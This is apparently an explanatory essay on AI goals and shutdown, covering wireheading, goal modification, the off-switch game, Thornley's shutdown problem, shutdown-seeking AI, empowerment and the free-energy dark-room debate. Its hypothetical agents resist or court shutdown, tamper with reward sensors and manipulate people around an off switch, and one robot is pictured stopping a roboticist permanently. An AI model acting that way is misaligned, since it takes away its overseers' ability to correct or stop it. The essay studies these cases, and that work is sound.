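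The same problem can arise with a promise instead of a threat. Suppose Alice will give a paperclip AI 100 paperclips today if she expects to get 30 back tomorrow. Once the AI has the 100, returning 30 would only reduce its total. Alice foresees this and gives it nothing. If the AI visibly changes its utility function to one that heavily penalizes breaking promises, Alice makes the deal and the AI ends up with 70 paperclips, which is better than 0 by its original goal. Parfit's man takes the drug for a similar reason. It helps him only because the robber can see that threats no longer work.

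Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its goal. An agent much more powerful than everyone else would rarely care how others treat it. But in very fierce competition, agents might have to give up almost all of their original goals to survive.

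A more intelligent agent should be better at recognizing which changes to its final goal would benefit it, so that goal may come to depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less every combination of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment. They accept a weaker version, which says that each of these combinations is possible in some environment.

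A series of such changes can also end in disaster. In another of their examples, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they now value the extra thumbtacks from peace more than the paperclips they would lose, which is all of them. Each change was sensible by the standard the AI had at the time, but the first AI now works against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule against accepting any later change that was worse by its original goal, though its ally might then have trusted it less.

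Miller and colleagues do not count wireheading as an exception to the claim that intelligent agents keep their goals. If a machine tampers with the memory unit that records its progress, they conclude that we were wrong about its goal, which was a high number all along. This describes Omohundro's counter-maximising machine well. It fits the hedonistic agent less well, because that agent's utility function does change, and we could not have predicted the change from the original function alone. If we explained every case of wireheading this way, no evidence could count against the claim.

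Their reasoning can even lead an agent to wirehead for the sake of its original goal. Suppose people offer the paperclip AI a deal. If it changes its utility function so that every outcome counts as perfect, they will run a factory that makes more paperclips than the AI could make while they fought it. If each side can check that the other will do its part, the AI should accept. Like an agent that takes the Simpleton Gambit, it gives up its capacity to pursue a goal because doing so serves its present goal.

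### What more intelligence would change

More intelligence makes wireheading more likely in an agent that wants reward, because the agent gets better at seizing control of its reward signal and at stopping anyone from taking that control away. A less capable agent with the same goal might clean an office for years because it can't find a way to get more reward. We could then infer little from its good record about what it would do if it were smarter.

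If an agent wants a clean floor and judges changes by its present goal, more intelligence usually makes it less likely to wirehead. A smarter agent is less likely to think that tape removes dirt, or to accidentally enter a command that erases its goal. The main exception is a bargain like the one with the paperclip AI, which a smarter agent might be more likely to find.

Evidence from people is hard to interpret. Yampolskiy cites a finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs, and suggests people without a fixed goal explore more. He also thinks people with a cause they would never give up, such as Gandhi, are much less likely to wirehead. But trying a drug is very different from giving up everything else for it, so the finding is weak evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

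Many agents may want both reward and other things, as Turner thinks people do. Suppose a robot gives weight w to its reward and 1 − w to the state of the floor, and cleaning scores 0.9 on both. Cleaning is then worth 0.9 whatever w is. If the robot fakes its score and rests, it gets a reward of 1 and a dirty floor worth 0, for a total of w, so it prefers this only if w is above 0.9. A more skilful robot might be able to fake its score and keep cleaning, which is worth w + 0.9 × (1 − w). This is more than 0.9 for any positive w, so even a slight desire for reward would lead it to tamper with its score, although the floor would stay as clean as before.

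## When switching oneself off is the best choice

### Staying on as a means

An agent that has taken control of its reward signal usually has to keep running to collect the reward. Most other goals also give an agent a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off.

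*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot compares a future in which someone unplugs it with one in which it keeps playing. It can't win games while unplugged, so it will try to prevent this, and if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it will want to stop the roboticist permanently.

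The argument doesn't require a fear of death or a survival instinct. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot that is otherwise indifferent to dying still has to avoid it if dying would prevent it from achieving its goal. They quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Self-preservation is therefore a means to a goal, and an agent has no reason to preserve itself when doing so no longer serves that goal. Russell claims only that the argument for self-preservation holds for "more or less any definite objective", and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) stresses the words "more or less". The argument is weaker for an agent that has copies of itself, as Bostrom noted, but Omohundro still expects each copy of the chess robot to want to survive, because each copy is surer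 of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

### Goals that favour switching off

Suppose the coffee robot's only goal is that Anna gets a cup of coffee this morning. Once she has it, the robot gains nothing by staying on. If its utility function also subtracts a little for the electricity it uses, it should then switch itself off.

However, the robot can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes an AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. It has made a million and is 99.999% confident of success, but it can always raise that probability slightly by checking again or making more. The paper calls this behaviour "entrenchment". If the coffee robot is 99.9% sure that Anna has her coffee, and checking again would let it fix half of the cases in which she doesn't, the check is worth 0.0005 of a cup.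 The robot should switch off if the electricity for the check costs more than that, but keep checking if electricity is free.

Other goals favour switching off from the start. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and suggests that the weaker of two AIs with the same goal might destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. For example, an old robot and a new one might share a limited power supply. Together they clean 35 rooms a day, but the new robot could clean 50 if it had all the power. If the old robot wants as many clean rooms as possible, it should switch itself off. People sometimes give their lives to protect others for a similar reason.

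An agent may also prefer shutdown because, by its own standard, every future in which it keeps running is worse than one in which it shuts down. The second cleaning robot was in this position because it could only lose points. But its choice depended on our counting the hours after shutdown as zeros.

### Death for an ideal agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) works out where that zero comes from for AIXI and similar agents. At each step, such an agent receives an observation and a reward, together called a percept, and the paper defines death as the end of all percepts. The agent is a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so it can't act again once percepts stop.

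The probabilities that an agent assigns to all possible next percepts normally add up to 1, but AIXI's can add up to less. This is because AIXI bases its predictions on computer programs, some of which stop producing output, and no general method can identify and remove all of them. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1 a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For example, if a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to a clean reading and 0.3 to a dirty one, and no other reading is possible, the remaining 0.1 is its estimated chance of dying at the next step.

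We could also picture death as a permanent state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this state is equivalent to the end of all percepts, provided that its reward is 0. In both cases, death adds nothing to the expected total reward. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth 0, although nobody specified that value in its design.

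Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action whose value isn't 0:

- **Theorem 7:** If no reward is below 0, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, and since some other action isn't worth 0 and no reward is negative, that action must be worth more.
- **Theorem 8:** If all rewards are below 0 and some action leads to certain, immediate death, the agent takes such an action. Death is worth 0 and everything else is worth less.

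### Moving the zero

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. It can do dull work for a reward of 0.2 per step, do interesting work for 0.5 per step, or switch itself off. The first column of numbers below gives the total reward for each option. In the second, we subtract 1 for each step the agent stays on, which turns 0.2 into −0.8 and 0.5 into −0.5. In the third, we also subtract 1 for each step after shutdown.

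| Option | Original total | Only living steps shifted | Steps after shutdown shifted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull work | 2 | −8 | −8 |
| Interesting work | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Interesting work scores 3 more than dull work in every column. But switching off is the worst option in the first column and the best in the second, because we subtracted 10 from each kind of work and nothing from switching off. Like the slot-machine player who can leave, the agent has an option that the subtraction doesn't affect.

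The reversal disappears in the last column, where the reward for death shifts along with the other rewards. Designers can make it shift by adding a permanent death state to the agent's model of its environment and choosing the reward there. If they don't, the value of death stays at 0 however they shift the other rewards.

A smaller shift does not always reverse the decision. If we subtract only 0.3 per living step, the reward is −0.1 for dull work and 0.2 for interesting work, so the agent still prefers interesting work to switching off. It prefers shutdown only when its best way of staying on is worth less than 0.

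The position of zero also affects how the agent treats risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the agent before it receives the reward. The first reward counts at half its size, the second at a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes them to −2 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one. Always choosing the safe action is then worth −2 and always choosing the risky one −1/3, so the agent should take the risk.

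Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards in effect sets how strongly such an agent tries to preserve itself. In each case, the agent correctly calculates which option scores best and chooses it. But if its designers subtracted 1 merely to make the scores easier to read, the shutdown results from their mistake rather than the agent's.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can also misjudge its chance of dying. Suppose a robot starts out thinking that its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death at each step. If the environment is dangerous, the robot's chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A robot that has survived them should therefore lower its belief that the environment is dangerous from 50% to about 11%. Only its own death would be evidence of danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove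 that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying shrinks towards 0 on the course of action it follows, even in a dangerous environment.

### An ending or a missing forecast

Wyeth and Hutter question whether AIXI's missing probability should count as a chance of death. When a weather forecast stops at Saturday, we don't conclude that the world will end then. Likewise, a program that stops producing output may just have stopped making predictions. On this reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent has to allow for every way its history might continue.

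One cautious rule is to judge each plan by the worst of these continuations. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the plan has the same value as if the missing probability meant death. But if rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so an agent that followed this rule would not see the missing probability as an escape, and the reversal in the table would not occur. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this pessimism is justified, but they also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

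Their proposal changes how we interpret AIXI's beliefs, but a working off switch actually ends an agent's history. For such cases, Wyeth and Hutter let the utility function assign a number to histories that stop as well as to those that go on forever. The designers must then decide how good or bad an ending is, instead of leaving it at 0 by default.

### Can non-existence have a value?

It is not obvious that any number could be right. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people since Epicurus, who argued more than 2,000 years ago that death is "nothing to us". *Philosophical Suicide* (2011) recounts his reasoning that death is never present while we exist, and that we no longer exist when it is. David Hume, by contrast, argued in his essay "Of Suicide" (1777) that age, sickness or misfortune could make life worse than annihilation. Martin and colleagues quote him at the head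 of their paper.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Devine objected in 1978 that it makes no sense to call a decision to die rational, because we would have to compare being alive with being dead, and nobody knows enough about being dead. Cowley later added that someone who dies has no future to look forward to. *Beneficence cannot justify voluntary euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (2024) raises the related problem that if death removes the patient, it is hard to see how death could make the patient better off.

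The philosopher Richard Brandt instead described the choice as a comparison between possible courses of the world, one in which the person's life ends soon and others in which it ends later. Each contains a life of some length, so nobody has to know what death is like to compare them. The question is which course the person would choose if they made the best use of the available information and took all their desires into account. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have widely rejected the requirement to compare being alive with being dead.

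Brandt's reply seems right, partly because Devine's requirement would rule out too much. If we couldn't compare a shorter life with a longer one, we couldn't say that someone who takes medicine for a fatal infection has chosen well. The reply also helps with the worry about who benefits, because we can judge one life better than another without finding a moment after death when the person enjoys the difference.

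The same method works for artificial agents, since a utility function can compare a history of 12 steps with one of 1,000. But to compare histories of different lengths, we need to know whether an extra stretch makes a history better or worse. For a person, the answer doesn't depend on how we number things, but for an agent with a reward signal, subtracting 1 from every reward might mean that each step is now bad, or it might just be a change of units. We can't tell which from the numbers alone, so the designers have to specify when the agent should prefer running to not running.

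### Errors about the future

A decision to die could be rational in principle, but most such decisions may not be. The encyclopedia describes five conditions that the philosopher Margaret Battin proposed for a rational decision to die. The person must be able to reason about causes and consequences, have a realistic view of the world, and have adequate information. Death must also spare them future harm and fit their most fundamental interests and commitments.

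The encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that people often meet such conditions. The final decision is often impulsive, and the impulse often passes without intervention. Many people who feel it are ambivalent and hope someone will step in.

Depression distorts the comparison Brandt describes. He observed that it leads people to estimate probabilities badly and to focus on their present suffering rather than good things that may come later. It can also distort their beliefs about their work and relationships. Some studies have found symptoms of depression in over 90% of suicidal people. Mental illness doesn't by itself make someone irrational, and most people with depression do not act on suicidal thoughts. But depression is treatable, and a prediction someone makes while depressed is a poor guide to how their life would go. In *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide*, Brandt holds that others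 may be justified in intervening when a decision to die is clearly irrational.

Even an agent with sound judgement has a reason to learn more before switching itself off if it is unsure about its future, because the act is irreversible. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its future is worth −10 and a 30% chance that it is worth 20. The average is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = −1, so switching off now, for 0, looks slightly better than carrying on. But suppose the robot could find out which future it faces by waiting a day, which would lose it 1. It could then switch off if the future was bad and carry on if it was good. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5, much better than switching off at once. The agent in Theorem 8 has no such reason to wait because it knows its environment, but no person knows their future that well.

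### Acting on a preference about shutdown

So far, the agent has controlled its own switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent whose shutdown button humans control. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent this, and a 90% chance if it tries to cause it. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, trying to prevent the press is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, and trying to cause the press is worth 4.6. If it values shutdown at 12 instead, the three options are worth 10.2, 11 and 11.8, so it should try to get someone to press the button.

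Thornley proves a more general result, which doesn't require the agent to put numbers on outcomes. It assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
4. It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it is indifferent about.
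5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers a better chance of an outcome it likes more.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers staying on, and to cause them to press it if it prefers shutdown. The conditions do not favour either preference.

An agent with no preference between the two might be safer, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will rarely be in that position. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short life or a long one, and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. If its preferences are complete and transitive, and don't depend on what else is available, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to a short life with 3. Of the 36 possible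 pairs of a short life and a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6.

A patient agent will also give up something now to influence the button later. Suppose the fact-finder prefers discovering 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to discovering 5 on each day, and prefers 5 on each day to 5 today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to keep running tomorrow. Thornley shows that more patient agents will give up more, which is a problem because patience also makes agents more useful.

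### When someone asks the agent to shut down

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument but questions how some people use the theorem to support the claim that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to switch off. Thorstad replies that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers to eat it, but once Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it.

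A request to shut down is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent carries on, so an agent that cares about the harm may now prefer shutdown. The agent may also prefer shutdown because it cares about respecting people's wishes. It would then no longer be indifferent to interfering with the shutdown button after the request, so it would violate one of Thornley's conditions.

Both replies assume that the agent cares about harm to people or about what they want. A robot that cared only about coffee would learn from the request that someone was likely to press the button, and would have more reason to hurry. Thorstad answers that those who expect a catastrophe have to show that real AI systems would be this indifferent. It may be hard to build an AI that always does what we want, but that doesn't mean it would seriously harm us. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't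 always do what he wants but won't eat him. He makes a similar point about the argument that most goals favour self-preservation. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences.

Thornley's theorem can't settle this dispute because it takes the agent's preferences as given. Tests of how trained systems respond to shutdown are more relevant, though Thorstad thinks the tests done so far are too limited to support strong conclusions.

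The "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how a request to switch off can be evidence about what is best for a human. A robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 40% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 60% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, letting them decide is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the robot should leave the off switch working.

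If the human makes the right decision with probability q, letting them decide is worth

0.4 × q × 10 + 0.6 × (1 − q) × (−10) = 10q − 6

This is above 0 only if q is more than 0.6. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot should switch itself off even though it has no wish to stop existing, because the action is probably harmful and the robot can't rely on the human to prevent it.

Thornley has explored another approach, training agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which such agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game. They choose more or less at random between a short game and a long one, then collect as many coins as they can in that time. Thorstad objects that they would still choose at random even if the long game offered vastly more coins. Such an agent does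 not resist shutdown, but if its goal is to collect coins, choosing this way makes it less able to achieve that goal.

### A machine that wants only to shut down

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that sought its own death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of becoming more dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson similarly propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down, and placing obstacles in the way of that goal.

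For example, suppose the designers worry that an AI will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open only by breaking a code, and they promise to open the safe if it does enough useful work. As long as the AI can't hack, its best plan is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off.

Goldstein and Robinson use a goal-based measure of intelligence, so an AI that opens the safe and switches itself off has shown intelligence by doing so. They expect a weak AI to have trouble working out which abilities it needs, while a very capable one might shut down immediately. The most intelligent of these AIs could therefore be the one that runs for the shortest time.

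Suppose 20% of the AIs in a test can hack, and 90% of those shut down within a week, as do 5% of the others because of some fault. Out of 1,000 AIs, 180 that can hack and 40 that can't would shut down, so an AI that has shut down has about an 82% chance of being able to hack, up from 20%. If the button were on an open desk and pressing it took no hacking, nearly all of the AIs would shut down in the first minute, and we would learn almost nothing about their abilities.

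This goal also makes entrenchment less likely. An AI could be mistaken about whether it has made a thousand paperclips, but it can't wrongly believe that it has ceased to exist, since it would have to exist to believe anything. Once shut down, it also can't spend resources on checking that it succeeded. It might still take drastic precautions beforehand if it expected only one attempt, although Goldstein and Robinson think it would usually do better just to make a reasonable attempt.

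In 2015, the computer scientist Nate Soares and colleagues objected that AIs of this kind might manipulate people into switching them off. An AI that is supposed to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until its owner switches it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the process. The AI would then be shut down sooner if it did good work. They admit that the AI may resist attempts to give it a different goal. Conitzer discusses a variant in which shutdown is the AI's primary goal and a useful task is its secondary one.

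It may also be hard to give an AI exactly the goal of shutting itself down. If designers reward it for pressing a shutdown button during training, it may learn to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. To the designers, this would look a lot like wireheading, and the AI would have a strong reason to stay on.

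## Intelligence as adaptation and survival

The calculations that favoured shutdown compared options using the agent's own utility function. Many psychologists instead connect intelligence with adapting to one's environment. If adapting means surviving, an agent that switches itself off for good has failed to adapt, however well it calculated.

### Adaptation to the environment

*Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* traces this idea to a 1921 symposium, where several psychologists named adaptation to the environment as the purpose of intelligence. Others named abstract thinking or the ability to learn, but those skills could also serve adaptation.

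Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, takes the idea more literally than most. His example is Krypton, Superman's home planet, whose people ignore a scientist's warning that it is about to explode, and almost all of them die. Sternberg thinks letting this happen was unintelligent, whatever they would have scored on an intelligence test. He says much the same about people who overuse antibiotics until the drugs stop working.

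Some writers suggest that aliens have never visited us because intelligent species eventually destroy themselves. Sternberg rejects this on the grounds that intelligence is adaptive by definition, so skills that turn out to be fatal should be called something else. But a species that learned to build rockets could still wipe itself out with them, whether or not we called it intelligent, so his definition doesn't rule out self-destruction as the reason aliens haven't visited.

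Most people would probably say that the Kryptonians were intelligent but foolish. Sternberg considers a similar view, which treats wisdom as a separate ingredient. He objects that, on this view, someone who brilliantly designed a weapon and destroyed civilisation with it could still count as quite intelligent. This is a problem only for those who already think intelligence has to serve survival.

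Although cockroaches have existed for about 300 million years, Sternberg doesn't want to rank them among the most intelligent animals. He therefore distinguishes narrow adaptation, which means changing oneself to fit the environment, from broad adaptation, which also includes changing the environment or finding a new one. Unlike the robot that switched itself off, the robot with the tape may count as well adapted, because it has changed its surroundings to suit itself, but only until the staff notice and scrap it.

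Bruiger (2021) writes in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that "biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive". Living things are "autopoietic", meaning they continually produce and maintain themselves. Events matter to them because they depend on their environment and can die. On this view, a machine that doesn't maintain itself in this way is only a tool, and any intelligence it shows belongs to the people who made or use it.

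On this view, neither of our robots is intelligent, and neither would be even if it had spent the day cleaning. The view therefore gives no particular reason to call shutdown stupid. Bruiger also accepts that all living things count as intelligent simply because they are alive.

### Adaptation without survival

The AI researcher Pei Wang also defines intelligence as adaptation, but does not mention survival. Wang defines it as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen explains that adaptation here refers more to effort than to outcome. An intelligent system makes full use of its knowledge and resources, but may still fail.

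A robot could meet this standard and still switch itself off. If it has seen only a few days in the office, has little time to decide, and revises its plans as it learns more, its decision to shut down may be intelligent when it concludes that this is its best option. A robot that shuts down by rote every morning, however, does not adapt. Wang's definition also seems to exclude ideal agents that know their environment and have unlimited computing power, whether they seek death or avoid it, because they lack neither knowledge nor resources.

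Chen reports a survey in which Monett and Lewis asked experts, including AI researchers and engineers, to rate nine definitions of intelligence. Wang's did best, though only 56% agreed or strongly agreed with it, and an agent can satisfy it without surviving.

### Keeping options open

Two formal proposals reward an agent for keeping its options open, and both give a low score to being switched off. Neither was meant as a complete definition of intelligence.

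Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a goal that would be useful to any creature. They noticed that players of the board game Othello do better when they seek positions that give them more possible moves. Money gives a person more options, and sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses:

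E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is the sensor reading that follows. I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, including ways it never will. Influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. For example, being able to make a certain neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result, even though a neurosurgeon might notice that you can do it.

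Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, show that the formula for empowerment simplifies to log₂ N when every action has one certain outcome, where N is the number of different readings the agent can bring about. In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, an agent that could take five steps had between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment, depending on where it stood, because it could reach 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

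A smaller grid is enough to show what happens when an agent switches itself off. Suppose our robot's office has three rows of three squares. At each step, the robot can stay still or move to a square directly beside, in front of or behind it. Its sensor reports its position, and we look two steps ahead.

| State of the robot | Readings it can bring about | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| On, in the middle | 9 | 3.17 |
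| On, at the middle of a wall | 7 | 2.81 |
| On, in a corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Off | 1 | 0 |

A robot that is off can't affect its reading, so N is 1 and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. This is the lowest possible score, and Salge and colleagues equate it with death. But the score measures how much a robot can affect its reading in its current situation, not how intelligent it is. A robot locked in a cupboard with no room to move would also score 0, even if it was working out a clever way to escape once someone opened the door.

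An off switch can raise empowerment as long as nobody presses it. If there is a switch in one corner, and we count a blank reading as a seventh possible outcome, the score for that corner rises from 2.58 to 2.81 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore have a reason to want the switch but not to use it. It might also clean poorly. Salge and colleagues note that such an agent won't seek out a goal in a state with low empowerment, so it could leave a mess in the corner.

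### Counting whole futures

The other proposal comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, count the paths that a system might follow over a period of time, rather than the states in which it might end up. They call the variety of these paths causal path entropy. With a sum in place of their integral, the formulas are:

S = −k × Σ P(path) × ln P(path)

F = T × (the gradient of S)

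P is the probability of a path given the system's present state, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which gives the result units of entropy. The force F pushes the system in the direction that most rapidly increases the variety of its future paths, and T sets the strength of the push. Wissner-Gross described the process to Inside Science as "trying to capture as many future histories as possible".

In simulations, this force pushed a particle to the centre of a box. It also made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it there, since a pole can easily reach any other angle from that position. In another simulation, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. Two other discs pulled both ends of a string at the same time to bring an object within reach.

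The results are impressive for a single rule, but Wissner-Gross and Freer chose puzzles whose solutions opened up new paths, which is what the rule rewards. A real agent would also have to predict those paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that it could do so by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. Learning such a model would presumably take a good deal of intelligence.

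The force disappears if the system and its surroundings are fully predictable, so we need some randomness to apply the idea to our grid. Suppose the robot's motors are so unreliable that it is equally likely to end each step on any square within reach, including its own. From a corner, the first step has three possible squares and contributes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The second step adds 1.86 bits on average, for a total of 3.45 after rounding. The total is 3.87 bits from the middle of a wall and 4.39 from the middle of the room. If the robot is off, it has only one possible path, so its entropy is 0.

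Path entropy doesn't distinguish between what a system does and what happens to it, so the dead robot's path entropy isn't always 0. If people kept kicking the robot around the office, it would have many possible paths and therefore a positive entropy. Its empowerment would still be 0, because it would have no influence over where it landed.

### A wireheader with all its options

The robot with the tape sits in a corner all day. If it still has its position sensor, its empowerment is 2.58 bits, the same as that of a working robot passing through the corner. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the maximum in the formula is used to score a state, not to predict what anyone will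 do. A robot that keeps all its options and never uses them can therefore score as well as one that uses them constantly.

The tape would matter more if the dirt sensor were the robot's only sensor. Before the tape was applied, the robot could choose between a clean reading and a dirty one, so its empowerment was 1 bit. The tape makes every reading clean, so unless the robot has time to remove it, its empowerment is 0, the same as if it were switched off.

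Other kinds of wireheading increase empowerment. Suppose an agent finds a delusion box that can show it any of 1,000 images. It can now bring about 1,000 different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. It could never get more than 3.17 bits by moving around the office. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore have a strong reason to find a delusion box and stay near it. Measuring the agent's influence on the world outside the box would avoid this, but Klyubin and colleagues deliberately define what an agent does by what it perceives, so that it can work out its empowerment without an outside view of the world.

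### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston also starts from survival, but his theory seems to recommend the opposite of keeping one's options open. According to his free-energy principle, living things survive by minimising surprise. "Surprise" has a technical meaning here:

surprise = −log₂ P(s | m)

Surprise is the improbability of a sensation s according to the agent's model m of the world. An agent usually can't calculate surprise directly, so it minimises another quantity, free energy, which is never lower than surprise. It can reduce free energy by improving its predictions or by acting so that they come true.

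Critics object that the best way to avoid surprises is to find an empty, dark room and stay there. Apart from the need for food, nothing there will be unexpected. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, describe this as a way to "hack" the minimisation of prediction error. It closely resembles wireheading, since the prediction-seeking agent also makes its input predictable when it has its delusion box show an endless row of zeros.

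*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among four busy scenes. In the dark room, its surprise is −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits at every moment. Outside, where the four scenes keep changing, its surprise is 2.01 bits. The animal therefore finds the dark room more surprising, even though the input there is more monotonous, and leaves.

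A cave-dwelling animal that expects darkness with 97% probability has a surprise of 0.04 bits in the dark and should stay there. Friston accepts this and points out that such animals exist. Evolution has given each species expectations that suit the place where it lives.

Thornton, the information theorist, objects that almost any behaviour minimises surprise if we may choose the agent's expectations freely. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise. Each sees a pink blob. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects the world to be much as people think it is, recognises the blob as a pink elephant, and flees. Friston answers that evolution limits the expectations, because animals with unsuitable models die out. Clark, the philosopher, agrees that this narrows the choice but doubts that it explains every important feature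 of a human mind.

Sun and Firestone reopened the debate by pointing to things people do that are hard to explain as useful exploration, such as dancing, riding rollercoasters and giving to charity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will be curious, because exploring now prevents errors later. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that agents expect good outcomes. In Sun and Firestone's summary of this reply, an animal predicts a full stomach and, when it gets hungry, eats to make the prediction true.

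This kind of optimism leads back to wireheading. A robot that confidently predicts clean readings can make its prediction true by cleaning or by taping over its sensor. It would avoid the tape only if its model also predicted, with enough confidence, that the sensor would stay uncovered.

Friston's reply refutes the claim that every agent that minimises surprise must end up in a dark room. It is weaker as an explanation of why people and most animals don't, because that explanation depends mostly on what they expect. The philosopher Colin Klein similarly argues that a theory of the brain must do more than accommodate all behaviour, since a theory of grammar can fit everything people say and still be wrong about how they produce it. We also can't use the principle to judge who is intelligent, because the cave animal that never moves may minimise surprise just as well as an explorer.

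### Bees, soldiers and the question of whose survival counts

Living things sometimes destroy themselves in ways that help others. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the bear's skin. Damaged cells in the body often dismantle themselves, which helps prevent cancer. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Whether these acts are adaptive depends on whose survival we consider.

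| Act | The individual | Its genes | Its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bee stings the bear | Harmed | Helped, if her relatives survive | Helped, if the colony survives |
| The damaged cell destroys itself | Harmed | Helped, since the body's other cells carry almost the same genes | Helped, if we count the body as its group |
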